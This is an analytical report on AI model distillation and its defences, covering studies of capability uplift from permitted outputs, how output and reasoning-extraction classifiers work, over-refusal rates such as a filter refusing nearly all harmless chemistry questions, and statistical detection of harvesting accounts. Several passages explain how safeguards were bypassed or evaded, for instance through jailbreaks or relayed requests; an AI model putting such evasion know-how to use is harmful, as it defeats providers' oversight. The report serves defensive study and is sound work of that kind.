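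Every training run began with the same pretrained student. In one condition, the student learned from the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions, which a customer normally sees. In the other, it also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The teacher worked on programming and defensive security tasks, according to the Spanish news site OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

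OpenAI tested both students on cybersecurity benchmarks after fine-tuning, and the student with the exact traces usually did better. OpenAI then gave both students further reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to success, and tested them again. This time, OKDIARIO reports, the student with the exact traces did better only at the highest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less computation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the same result more favorably, as an advantage that persisted "at higher inference budgets", meaning when the model could do more computing for each answer. Neither outlet reports the size of the differences.

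OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning traces may limit the transfer of capabilities for cyberattacks. Let B be the student model's score before distillation, V its score after training on visible answers, and R its score after training on the exact traces as well. OpenAI measured R − V, which suits its question about the traces but does not show how much the visible answers teach. A provider that wants to know whether its permitted answers are dangerous needs to measure V − B.

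R − V can be 5 points whether the visible answers did a lot of harm or almost none. Suppose B is 20, V is 40 and R is 45. Then the visible answers did most of the harm, and hiding the reasoning prevented little of it. If B is still 20 but V is 21 and R is 26, the visible answers were almost harmless.

At lower computation, the student that had learned from ordinary visible output was better after reinforcement learning, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on hiding the reasoning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for general reasoning ability, where easily obtained data led to as much improvement as the full hidden traces. They did not study dangerous capabilities, but their finding suggests that testing a defense straight after fine-tuning can make it look stronger than it is.

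### A measurement in hazardous chemistry

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, measured the gain over an untrained baseline, which is what a provider needs to know. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. They had a set of eight written tasks about chemical weapons and scored three models on it. W is the score of a weaker, freely downloadable model, S is the score of a stronger model whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed, and F is the score of the weaker model after it had trained on answers that the stronger model's safeguards permitted. They then calculated

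share of the gap recovered = (F − W) / (S − W).

If the weak model scored 1, the strong one 3.5 and the trained one 2, training would have closed 1 / 2.5, or 40 percent, of the gap between the weak and strong models. The actual figure was about 39 percent for the main pair of models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Two precautions make this stronger evidence of generalization. The researchers excluded material that an AI model rated as directly useful for weapons, so the student could not simply have been collecting pieces of the forbidden answers, though the AI model may have missed some. They also started from a version of the weak model that never refused, so the improvement was in skill and not in willingness to answer.

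The uplift grew with the strength of the teacher and with the number of answers, so accumulation and generalization both contributed. It also depended heavily on subject matter, with answers from related but distinct fields giving much less uplift. Training on forbidden answers gave more uplift than training on permitted ones, which Kaunismaa and colleagues take to mean that current safeguards reduce the danger without removing it.

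The effect of subject matter is somewhat reassuring about the commercial campaigns. Most of the known harvests targeted coding, office work and general reasoning, which are far from hazardous chemistry. By this measurement, a million such answers should transfer less than a million from a neighboring field. The effect also seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that a distilled model can become dangerous in biology or cybersecurity even when the harvest contains little about either. Both could be true, because a commercial harvest is vastly larger than an academic data set, and because ordinary coding is much closer to cybersecurity than to chemistry. But the chemistry result does not confirm the broader claim.

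### How far to trust the scores

The 40 percent figure depends on how well someone can score written answers to difficult technical questions. Kaunismaa and colleagues began with a method from earlier work that counts how many expected technical terms appear in an answer. They found that it often missed errors serious enough to make the whole answer useless, so they built a second method. In it, another AI model compares parts of an answer with the same parts of reference answers and scores them from 0 to 8, where 4 means equal quality. They tested both methods.

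| Check | Counting technical terms | Comparing with reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human experts on which of two answers was better | 75% | 88% |
| Share of deliberately inserted mistakes that lowered the score | 10.5% | 50.9% |
| Score of expert-vetted published procedures for harmless tasks | about 40% of terms | 4.6 |
| Score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same harmless tasks | 82% of terms | 2.6 |

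Counting terms ranked the model's answers far above procedures that experts had checked, so a study that used only this method could report progress that was mostly a gain in vocabulary. The comparison method ranked them correctly but missed nearly half of the inserted mistakes. Always choosing the longer answer agreed with the experts 72 percent of the time, about as often as counting terms did, so the researchers controlled the length of answers. The expert check covered only 120 pairs of answers on four of the eight tasks.

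On the harmless tasks, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.8, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.6 and the published procedures 4.6. If a trained Llama recovered 40 percent of the gap between the two models there too, it would score about 1.5, a third of the published procedures' score. This mixes two sets of tasks and is only an illustration, but it shows that a student model can close a large share of the gap to a stronger model and still be far from competent.

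A written score is also an uncertain guide to laboratory results, because one serious mistake can ruin a procedure. If a model has an 80 percent chance of describing each step of a 20-step procedure correctly, it gets all 20 right about 1 percent of the time. At 88 percent per step, it succeeds about 8 percent of the time. That is almost a sevenfold increase, but the procedure still fails more than nine times in ten. The same modest gain on paper can look alarming or negligible, depending on how much an attacker can check and correct along the way. Kaunismaa and colleagues compared written answers, so the gain they measured does not directly show whether anybody could carry them out.

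The models are old by late-2026 standards. The gain rose with the teacher's strength, so a current teacher might transfer more, but a current student starts from a higher level, and current safeguards permit different answers. The experiment also covered only chemistry. Biology may behave differently if more of its difficulty lies in handling living material, and the experiment cannot settle that.

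### Teaching a skill or drawing one out

Permitted answers might help a student model by teaching it something new or by making it better at using what it learned in earlier training. Kaunismaa and colleagues call their method elicitation, which suggests the second explanation. Freely downloadable models have been trained on a great deal of chemistry before anyone fine-tunes them, and a few thousand good examples may mainly show them what a careful answer looks like.

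If the student already has the knowledge, a provider achieves little by withholding facts from the teacher's answers, and even a mediocre teacher might be enough. Stronger teachers produced larger gains, which is evidence against the idea that any set of tidy examples would work as well, though a stronger teacher may also be better at bringing out what the student knows.

A study from a different field supports the other side. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained an American open model for financial reasoning on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a more advanced Chinese model. The American model improved, but a model trained on its own answers reached the same score. The three work at CTGT, a company that sells AI for finance, and a result about finance need not hold for hazardous science. Still, the study shows that a gain after distillation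 does not necessarily come from the teacher.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) approached the question by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data, then training language models with 6.9 billion parameters each from scratch. The team came mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They designed their stricter filter to err toward removing too much, and it removed about 8.4 percent of the documents in the main data set. They saw no loss of unrelated ability.

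They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models remained substantially resistant for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after a model had learned the material, usually failed within several hundred steps. A student that lacks the underlying knowledge thus needs far more relevant text than one that has only been trained to refuse.

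Needing 300 million tokens would not stop a large harvester, since that is between 0.075 and 0.2 percent of Lambert's estimate for the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February. But O'Brien and colleagues used text on the dangerous subject itself, which is what a provider's filter tries to block. A filter on answers is therefore useful when the student model starts without the knowledge, because it can keep a harvester from easily obtaining the text that would restore that knowledge.

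The harvester chooses the student, so a company that wants dangerous knowledge can avoid this protection by starting from a model whose developer filtered nothing. Even the filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the text they received, for instance through a search tool. None of the defenses the team tested held against an attack that combined supplying such information with further training. The models were small, and the researchers measured their knowledge with harmless test questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge.

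O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on forbidden text, while Kaunismaa and colleagues trained ordinary models on permitted text. Training a filtered model on permitted text would show much better than either study whether permitted answers teach a model new knowledge or mostly draw out what it already has. Almost no gain would mean the answers had mostly been drawing out old knowledge, while a gain as large as an ordinary model's would mean they had been teaching.

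### What deliberate training added to gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an adversary with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods. The data included material aimed directly at biology and cybersecurity, so this adversary had more to work with than someone harvesting harmless answers would.

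Even so, the trained model remained behind OpenAI o3, which OpenAI rated below its High capability level in both fields. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on all the others. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 model with web access. It never matched human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had added data for that purpose.

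Part of the measured improvement came from removing refusals. The released model scored zero on one biology test because it declined to answer, while the trained version scored higher than human experts. Comparing only those two scores would badly overestimate what the training had taught. The comparison is fairer on most of the biology tests, which were harmless stand-ins that the released model answered readily.

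The study is evidence that extra training does not add unlimited skill. Wallace and colleagues also briefly tried supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training that harvesters use, for cybersecurity and found it minimally effective. They expected modest gains because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively before release. A weaker student with a much stronger teacher, as in the chemistry study, has more room to improve.

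The gpt-oss result also complicates the evidence on filtering training data. OpenAI had removed hazardous biosecurity material from the model's pretraining data and cut several biology-related data sets by about half. Yet gpt-oss showed no clear deficit in biology compared with o4-mini, which had not had the same cut. This is compatible with the findings of O'Brien and colleagues, who attempted a near-complete removal of the relevant text. Filtering apparently has to be extensive to keep a model ignorant of a subject.

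OpenAI had a stake in the outcome because the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. But the researchers compared their fully trained gpt-oss with rival open models that had no such training, which would tend to exaggerate the danger gpt-oss added.

Their comparison is more than a year old, and open models have since improved, at least in cybersecurity. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, as The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. On a test of exploiting known browser flaws, K3 scored 32.2 percent and the American models 76.2 percent. The institutes concluded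 that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it access to the network, and its safeguards did not block such work.

The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain why K3 trails, but it could equally explain how K3 got so far, since the US government accuses Moonshot of using Claude to develop it. The institutes tested finished models, so their scores cannot separate skill gained through distillation from Moonshot's own work. The tests do establish that the reassuring ceiling in the gpt-oss study applied to one model in 2025.

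### Traits that travel through unrelated data

All of these experiments involve training material with some connection to the skill the researchers measured. In subliminal learning, the connection is invisible. Researchers gave a teacher model a quirk, such as a liking for owls, and a student trained on its output acquired the same liking, even though the data never mentioned owls. According to a research outline from the University of Oxford, the student learned only from the teacher's text and had no access to the teacher's output probabilities.

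This is an extreme case for judging data by its content. The training data never mentions owls, so a filter would have nothing to block. However, the effect concerns a preference, which is far simpler than the ability to carry out a complicated task.

The effect probably also depends on how closely the two models are related. If teacher and student start from the same base model, a student that imitates the teacher's text may move toward the teacher's parameters in general, including whichever ones encode the quirk. If the student starts from different parameters, training on the same text should change it in ways that have no particular connection with owls.

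The finance study is consistent with this. Across 76 pairs of questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash was about 45 points more censored on questions sensitive to China than on matched controls. The models that Yu and colleagues trained on its answers gained financial skill but stayed at the original American model's level of censorship. This result covers only one trait in one pairing of teacher and student models, so it cannot prove the rule. The training data were also about finance, so the censorship may never have come up.

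Companies that harvest answers from Claude or GPT generally train their own models, so subliminal transfer is an unlikely route for them. A developer distilling its own large model into a smaller related one is more exposed to it, and that practice is usually authorized. The chemistry result looks like a different phenomenon. The teacher and student came from different companies, the transferred ability was a skill, and the gain shrank when the answers came from other fields, as one would expect if the student was learning from the content of the answers.

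## What output classifiers can and cannot stop

An output classifier blocks the same answers for everyone, so data harvested from a model with one consists almost entirely of permitted material. This works even if the provider doesn't know who is harvesting. Spreading requests over thousands of accounts or buying logs from a reseller doesn't get around it, because the classifier acts while the model is writing the answer.

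A student model learns less about a forbidden task when a classifier withholds the forbidden answers. Those answers usually move its parameters most directly toward the task, and they contain specific facts that it could not infer from related examples. In the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, a student trained on forbidden answers recovered 50.9 percent of the gap to the stronger model, compared with 33.7 percent for one trained on permitted answers, a reduction of about a third.

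A classifier limits what each answer may contain, but not how many permitted answers a harvester can collect or how good they are. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the harvester obtains. They also depend on the teacher. When Kaunismaa and colleagues used the newer Claude 4 Opus as the teacher, permitted answers alone closed 71.1 percent of the same gap, more than the older model's forbidden answers had. A provider that puts a better model behind an unchanged classifier therefore lets harvesters gain more from each answer.

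### How the production classifiers work

Anthropic has published the most detail about its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a first version that starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not write about. The list for chemical weapons allows high-school chemistry and information on common medications, but forbids help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

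A language model without safety training then writes thousands of queries and answers for every category on the list. The researchers expand this set by translating the texts, rephrasing them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They fine-tune smaller language models on the labeled texts and add harmless material so that the classifiers learn what not to flag.

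The 2025 system had two classifiers, one for the query and one for the answer. The second ran while the main model was still writing, and after each token it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. Once the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer mid-sentence. Checking the answer during writing lets customers read the text as it appears.

The two classifiers each examined only one half of the exchange, either the query or the answer, and an answer can look harmless when read without the query. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the pair with a classifier that evaluates the answer together with the query. They also split the work into two stages to save computing power. The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes internally as it writes, so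 it adds almost no computation and can screen all traffic. Exchanges that look suspicious go to a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores.

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal. Fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe passed on would have ended in a refusal. The probe can wrongly flag many exchanges because each one gets a second check before any refusal.

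OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first determines only whether a text is about a sensitive topic such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines the texts that are. They give no error rate for OpenAI's system, so the published figures below are all Anthropic's.

| System | Ordinary traffic refused | Result against attacks |
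|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 44% | No universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts |
| 2025 improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 4.4% of generated attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers |
| 2026 two-stage system | 0.05% | One high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the fall in refusal rate from 0.38 to 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop, which is probably generous. The 2025 figure of 0.38 percent represents 19 of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic said the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. A version of the older design refused 0.073 percent of production traffic when Cunningham and colleagues measured it, so the improvement over that was about a third. Even so, the 2026 system takes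 much less compute to run and is harder to break.

All of these classifiers learned to recognize forbidden content. Their constitutions contain rules about subjects but none about bulk collection or training, so they cannot distinguish a harvester who asks for permitted material from any other customer. If the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba had triggered the 2026 system as often as general traffic does, it would have refused about 75,500 of them and let through the rest.

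The classifiers are much more effective against someone who wants to harvest forbidden answers. At the 4.4 percent success rate of the 2025 test, collecting 1,000 such answers would take about 22,700 attempts, and about 21,700 of those would fail. Honest customers don't run into a weapons filter thousands of times, so these failures would attract attention long before the collection was complete. A single attacker who needs one answer would succeed after about 23 attempts on average, which is far less conspicuous. (Real attackers would do better or worse than the generated attacks, depending on their skill.)

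### Choosing the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the provider sets the threshold at which the system refuses. Lowering that threshold stops more attacks but also turns away more honest customers. The prototype that put robustness first, for example, refused 44 percent of traffic.

For the improved version, Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives before choosing thresholds. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points of wrongful refusals on longer conversations and wrongly refuse at most 5 percent of single questions. On OR-Bench, a test of how often models refuse harmless questions, they could add at most 5 points. Among the settings within these limits, the researchers picked the one that stopped the most attacks. Larger classifiers and more training data stopped more attacks at the same rate of false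 positives, so better engineering can improve the trade-off.

A classifier with a low overall refusal rate can still refuse many requests in a particular field. Suppose one exchange in 500 is about advanced chemistry, and a classifier refuses a quarter of those and nothing else. It refuses 0.05 percent of all traffic, the same rate as Anthropic's 2026 system, but a chemist would find it nearly unusable. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry. Kaunismaa and colleagues cite a refusal rate of 26.05 percent from the same work on the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

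Within a dual-use field, a stricter threshold doesn't separate harvesters from researchers. Take again a field with 1,000,000 permitted exchanges, 1 percent of them harvested, and suppose that the total variation distance between harvested and legitimate exchanges is 1 percentage point. The share of harvested exchanges that a filter blocks can then be at most 1 point higher than the share of legitimate exchanges it blocks. The table shows the best a provider could do as it tightens the filter.

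| Share of legitimate exchanges blocked | Legitimate exchanges blocked | Harvested exchanges blocked, at most | Harvested exchanges left, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 200 | 9,800 |
| 10% | 99,000 | 1,100 | 8,900 |
| 50% | 495,000 | 5,100 | 4,900 |
| 90% | 891,000 | 9,100 | 900 |

After the first row, the provider blocks 99 more legitimate exchanges for each additional harvested one it blocks. The harvester can replace blocked exchanges by asking more questions, but a researcher who is refused usually needed that particular answer. The remaining 900 harvested exchanges may also be enough for some tasks. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that the student stopped improving after about 500 examples on some of their test tasks, though on others it was still improving at 10,000.

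OpenAI moved toward stricter settings with GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5 percent of inappropriate requests in one cybersecurity evaluation, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and halt tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. The 91.5 percent covers only requests that OpenAI wants refused, so a defender would also need the refusal rate for legitimate security work to judge whether the stricter setting is worth it.

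### Refusing almost a whole field

To test how a very strict filter affects ordinary chemistry, Kaunismaa and colleagues sent questions about making harmless organic compounds to the guarded demonstration system from Sharma and colleagues. The system refused 99.92 percent of them. It even refused to name the easiest and safest chemical to make.

The harvested answers were still useful for training. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained a student model on answers that the guarded system permitted, and it recovered 49.0 percent of the gap to the stronger model. A student trained on harmless chemistry answers from an unguarded model recovered 47.2 percent, and the small difference is probably due to chance. They conclude that in some domains the classifiers offer "essentially no protection", even with a high rate of false positives.

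The result has limits, because Anthropic built the system to test robustness rather than to serve paying customers, and its newer classifiers refuse far less. The system's strictness may also have given some protection against people who wanted the forbidden answers directly. When Anthropic opened a guarded demonstration to the public in February 2025, 339 experienced participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and only four got through all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. So a filter can be fairly good at protecting particular answers and still not limit what a student model learns from the others.

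The provider could also block neighboring subjects. Kaunismaa and colleagues measured how much a student gains from answers in fields at different distances from the forbidden task. The closest harmless answers gave the 33.7 percent already mentioned, and answers from a neighboring branch of organic chemistry gave 28.6 percent. The standard errors were 3.6 and 4.9 points, so the difference between those two may be due to chance. Answers about biology gave 16.9 percent and inorganic chemistry 11.2 percent.

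Kaunismaa and colleagues call this somewhat promising for defenders, because a provider would need to withhold only the closest subjects. But halving the gain from 33.7 percent to about 17 would mean withholding all of organic chemistry, the science behind most medicines, plastics and dyes. The provider would be refusing to answer questions from a large profession to halve what a few harvesters learn, and a harvester could recover some of the loss by switching to a stronger teacher model or collecting more answers.

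### Requests for hidden reasoning

Classifiers have done much better against harvesters who want reasoning traces. Providers withhold full traces from everyone, so a request for them is unusual. LawAI, a legal research institute, makes a similar distinction in discussing whether distillation steals trade secrets. It notes that anyone with an account can get ordinary outputs, but that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full nonpublic reasoning chains.

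Hardly anyone needs the exact text that a model wrote before it answered. A student who wants to see how to solve an equation can ask for the steps and get them. A few people do need the exact text, such as developers debugging an automated agent or researchers who study how models reason. But harvesters request it much more often, so the likelihood ratio for these requests is high.

Harvesters also can't easily remove this evidence. They can reword a phrase that a filter recognizes without losing anything, but to get the hidden reasoning they have to make the model produce it, and the classifier can look for that attempt in the query or the answer.

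On October 12, 2026, Anthropic reported that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted from Claude had fallen by 90 to 99 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. A classifier responsible for part of this drop has a false positive rate below 0.1 percent, and Anthropic describes it as about as robust as its safeguards against bioweapons. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that the classifier has two parts, both trained to recognize direct and indirect attempts to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. Anthropic had internal and external teams attack the classifier, then fixed the weaknesses they found.

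Suppose such a classifier catches 90 percent of harvested exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of legitimate ones. In a million exchanges, of which 1 percent are harvested, it flags 9,000 of the 10,000 harvested exchanges and 990 of the 990,000 legitimate ones, so about 90 percent of its flags are correct. It is 900 times as likely to flag a harvested exchange as a legitimate one. The dual-use filter in the earlier example, which flagged 5 percent of harvested exchanges and 4 percent of the rest, was 1.25 times as likely to do so.

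| Base rate | Correct flags, reasoning classifier (90% and 0.1%) | Correct flags, dual-use filter (5% and 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8.3% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 47.4% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 99.0% | 12.2% |

At a base rate of 1 percent, the odds are about 9 to 1 that a flagged request is harvested. Blocking is then worthwhile unless the harm of turning away a legitimate user is more than nine times the benefit of stopping one harvested exchange. The top row shows that even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms when harvesting is rare enough. Anthropic has not published the base rate of extraction attempts. The false positive rate may also be higher for some groups of customers than for others, as it was with chemistry.

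This calculation assumes that the classifier catches 90 percent of attempts. Anthropic's figure of 90 to 99 percent is instead the fall in the amount of reasoning extracted, and several measures besides the classifier contributed to it.

### Account limits and product changes

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* divides Anthropic's defenses into the classifier, restrictions on moving reasoning between accounts, and penalties for persistent abusers. It does not include how much each one contributed. If the restrictions had cut extraction in half, and the penalties had halved what remained, a classifier that caught only 60 percent of the rest would have brought the total reduction to 90 percent, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. With weaker restrictions and penalties, the classifier would have had to catch a larger share to reach the same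 total.

The restrictions change how the product works. When Claude reasons for a customer's software, Anthropic returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and the software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the system now checks whether the rest of the conversation is the same as when Claude produced the reasoning, and returns an error if it isn't. The check applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other recent models, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On some of the models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it.

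This check treats a harvester and a careful software company alike because it doesn't estimate anyone's purpose, and the company may have to rewrite its product. According to Anthropic, programs that shorten long conversations by summarizing the earlier parts are the most likely to need changes. Developers can choose to have the reasoning removed instead of receiving an error, but Claude then continues without it and may use many more tokens. The check still burdens legitimate users far less than refusing questions about their field would, since they can get all the same answers.

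The penalties depend on knowing which accounts belong together. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, sometimes within two hours after an operation began. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers, if it believes the filter's error rate is below 0.1 percent. This makes trial and error expensive for a harvester. It could also annoy honest customers, since one that sends a million requests might have several hundred wrongly blocked and be charged for some of them.

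Telling users when a safeguard acts lets honest users know why they got a different answer, but it also shows harvesters which requests were flagged. In June 2026 Anthropic apologized for running one of Fable 5's safeguards without letting users see when it acted, as quoted by Willison (2026). It had chosen an invisible safeguard because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so a visible one has to be more robust and takes longer to build. An invisible one could be narrower, with very few false positives. Anthropic decided this was the wrong trade-off and made flagged requests fall back visibly to an older model.

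OpenAI reported its own results in November. According to Asianet Newsable, attacks aimed at the reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For attacks aimed at the reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. If attempts are independent, the average number needed per success rose from about two to about 500 for the first kind of attack and from about four to about 110 for the second.

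These success rates come from OpenAI's internal tests, where automated attackers adapted to the defenses, and don't measure how much real harvesters took. The comparison is also between two models, and the newer one may be better at refusing on its own. OpenAI combines model-level safeguards with input and output classifiers, API restrictions and investigations of coordinated campaigns, and acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. The report gives no false positive rate, so readers can't calculate how many of OpenAI's blocks hit legitimate users.

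All of these results are the companies' own measurements. KultureGeek points out that no independent audit has confirmed Anthropic's, and that a fall on Anthropic's platform doesn't prove that the harvesters gave up, since they could be using other providers. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes, so a new method would probably be missing from the total until someone discovered it. Still, a tenfold reduction would be large even if the measurements were off by a good deal, and OpenAI's results support the same conclusion.

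### Why the success stops at hidden reasoning

A provider gives up very little by refusing to reveal hidden reasoning, because it never offered that text to anyone. Harvesters also want dual-use answers, but those are the product the provider sells, and a classifier trained to recognize requests for them would flag researchers too.

More training data would not help a classifier tell a harvester's ordinary dual-use question from the same question asked legitimately. Anthropic could build its reasoning classifier because it could collect or write examples of extraction attempts that differ from ordinary requests. For ordinary dual-use questions, the training data would contain identical copies of a question, one labeled "harvested" and the other "legitimate", so the classifier could learn only how common each label is.

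Anthropic measured reasoning tokens, although The Straits Times describes its result as a fall in the data harvested. If a company stopped trying to extract reasoning and collected the same number of ordinary answers instead, that would count as a complete success by Anthropic's measure. The company would lose something by switching, because in OpenAI's study, students trained on exact traces usually did better, and the advantage persisted after further reinforcement learning when the models could do more computing for each answer. But the visible answers would still teach the student as much as before.

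The limit is clearest with relayed requests. Moonshot forwarded customers' questions to Claude. Those customers had no interest in Claude's hidden reasoning, so an extraction classifier would find nothing unusual in their questions, and Moonshot could still train on the visible answers.

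## Judging the collection instead of the query

A single exchange usually provides too little evidence to justify a block, but a provider can combine the evidence from many exchanges with the same source. Even a very small difference between harvesters and legitimate customers can then be enough to tell them apart, as long as the difference is real and the provider knows which exchanges came from the same source.

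### How weak evidence adds up

Each time a provider reads another exchange, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that exchange's likelihood ratio. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. For n independent exchanges x₁ to xₙ from one source,

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log [H(xᵢ) / L(xᵢ)],

where H and L are again the probabilities that a harvester and a legitimate user send a given text. The odds now concern the source, such as an account, and no longer a single exchange. With natural logarithms the unit of evidence is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A text that is more common among legitimate users counts as negative evidence and lowers the total.

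Suppose a harvester's exchanges each carry 0.01 nats of evidence on average. One exchange then raises the odds that the source is harvesting by about 1 percent, which would not justify any action. Suppose also that one source in a thousand is harvesting, so the odds start at 1 to 999, and that the provider wants odds of 99 to 1 before it closes an account. The odds have to grow by a factor of 99 × 999 = 98,901, whose natural logarithm is about 11.5. At 0.01 nats per exchange, that takes about 1,150 exchanges.

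| Exchanges from one harvester | Total evidence | Odds that the source is harvesting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 nats | 1 to 904 |
| 100 | 1 nat | 1 to 368 |
| 500 | 5 nats | 1 to 7 |
| 1,000 | 10 nats | 22 to 1 |
| 1,150 | 11.5 nats | 99 to 1 |

These are averages, and individual harvesters vary. After 1,150 exchanges, the total has a standard deviation of almost 5 nats, and about half of harvesters would still be below the mark. The provider would need about 2,250 exchanges for 95 percent of them to pass it.

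Even the poor dual-use filter from the earlier examples becomes useful when its results are added up over a collection. It flagged 5 percent of harvested exchanges and 4 percent of legitimate ones, so each flag adds log(5/4), or 0.223 nats, to the log odds of harvesting, and each unflagged exchange subtracts about 0.0105. Over 10,000 harvested exchanges, 500 flags add 111.6 nats and 9,500 unflagged exchanges subtract 99.5. The remaining 12.1 nats raise the odds from 1:999 to about 179:1. Over 10,000 legitimate exchanges, the odds fall by a factor of about 78,000.

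None of this helps when harvesters and legitimate users send the same texts equally often. Each query's likelihood ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the sum stays 0 however many queries are added. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proves a version of this for groups of accounts. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, an honest group of customers behaves exactly as a harvesting campaign would. A monitor that may raise false alarms in at most a share α of weeks can then catch the campaign at most α/π of the time, because it would flag the honest group just as often. If such a group appears in one week out of five and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1 percent of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 5 percent of the time.

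A harvester who imitates legitimate users imperfectly delays detection but does not prevent it. Khilar applies the statistician Abraham Wald's result that the best test needs on average about ln(1/α)/D weeks, where α is the false alarm rate and D is the evidence that a typical week of the campaign provides. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent and 0.5 nats a week, that is about nine weeks, and halving D doubles it.

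Relayed requests may match ordinary ones individually but still differ from them as a collection. The two messages about the secret meeting were informative only when read together. Similarly, an account that relays genuine questions from fifty strangers may jump between subjects and writing styles as no single person would. Khilar notes that relays might differ from ordinary accounts in this way, but did not simulate a relay and calls doing so the most important open experiment.

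### Comparing harvesters with the right customers

The addition assumes that exchanges from one source are independent, which they rarely are. A company that sends a templated prompt once will probably send it ten thousand times, and the repetitions add little to what the first one revealed. In a simple statistical model where any two queries from the same customer have correlation ρ, n queries carry only as much evidence as

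n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 10,000 queries are worth about 99. The total in the example falls from 100 nats to 1, and no number of further queries from that customer would raise it above 1. A provider that ignored the correlation would become almost certain that an honest customer with unusual habits was a harvester.

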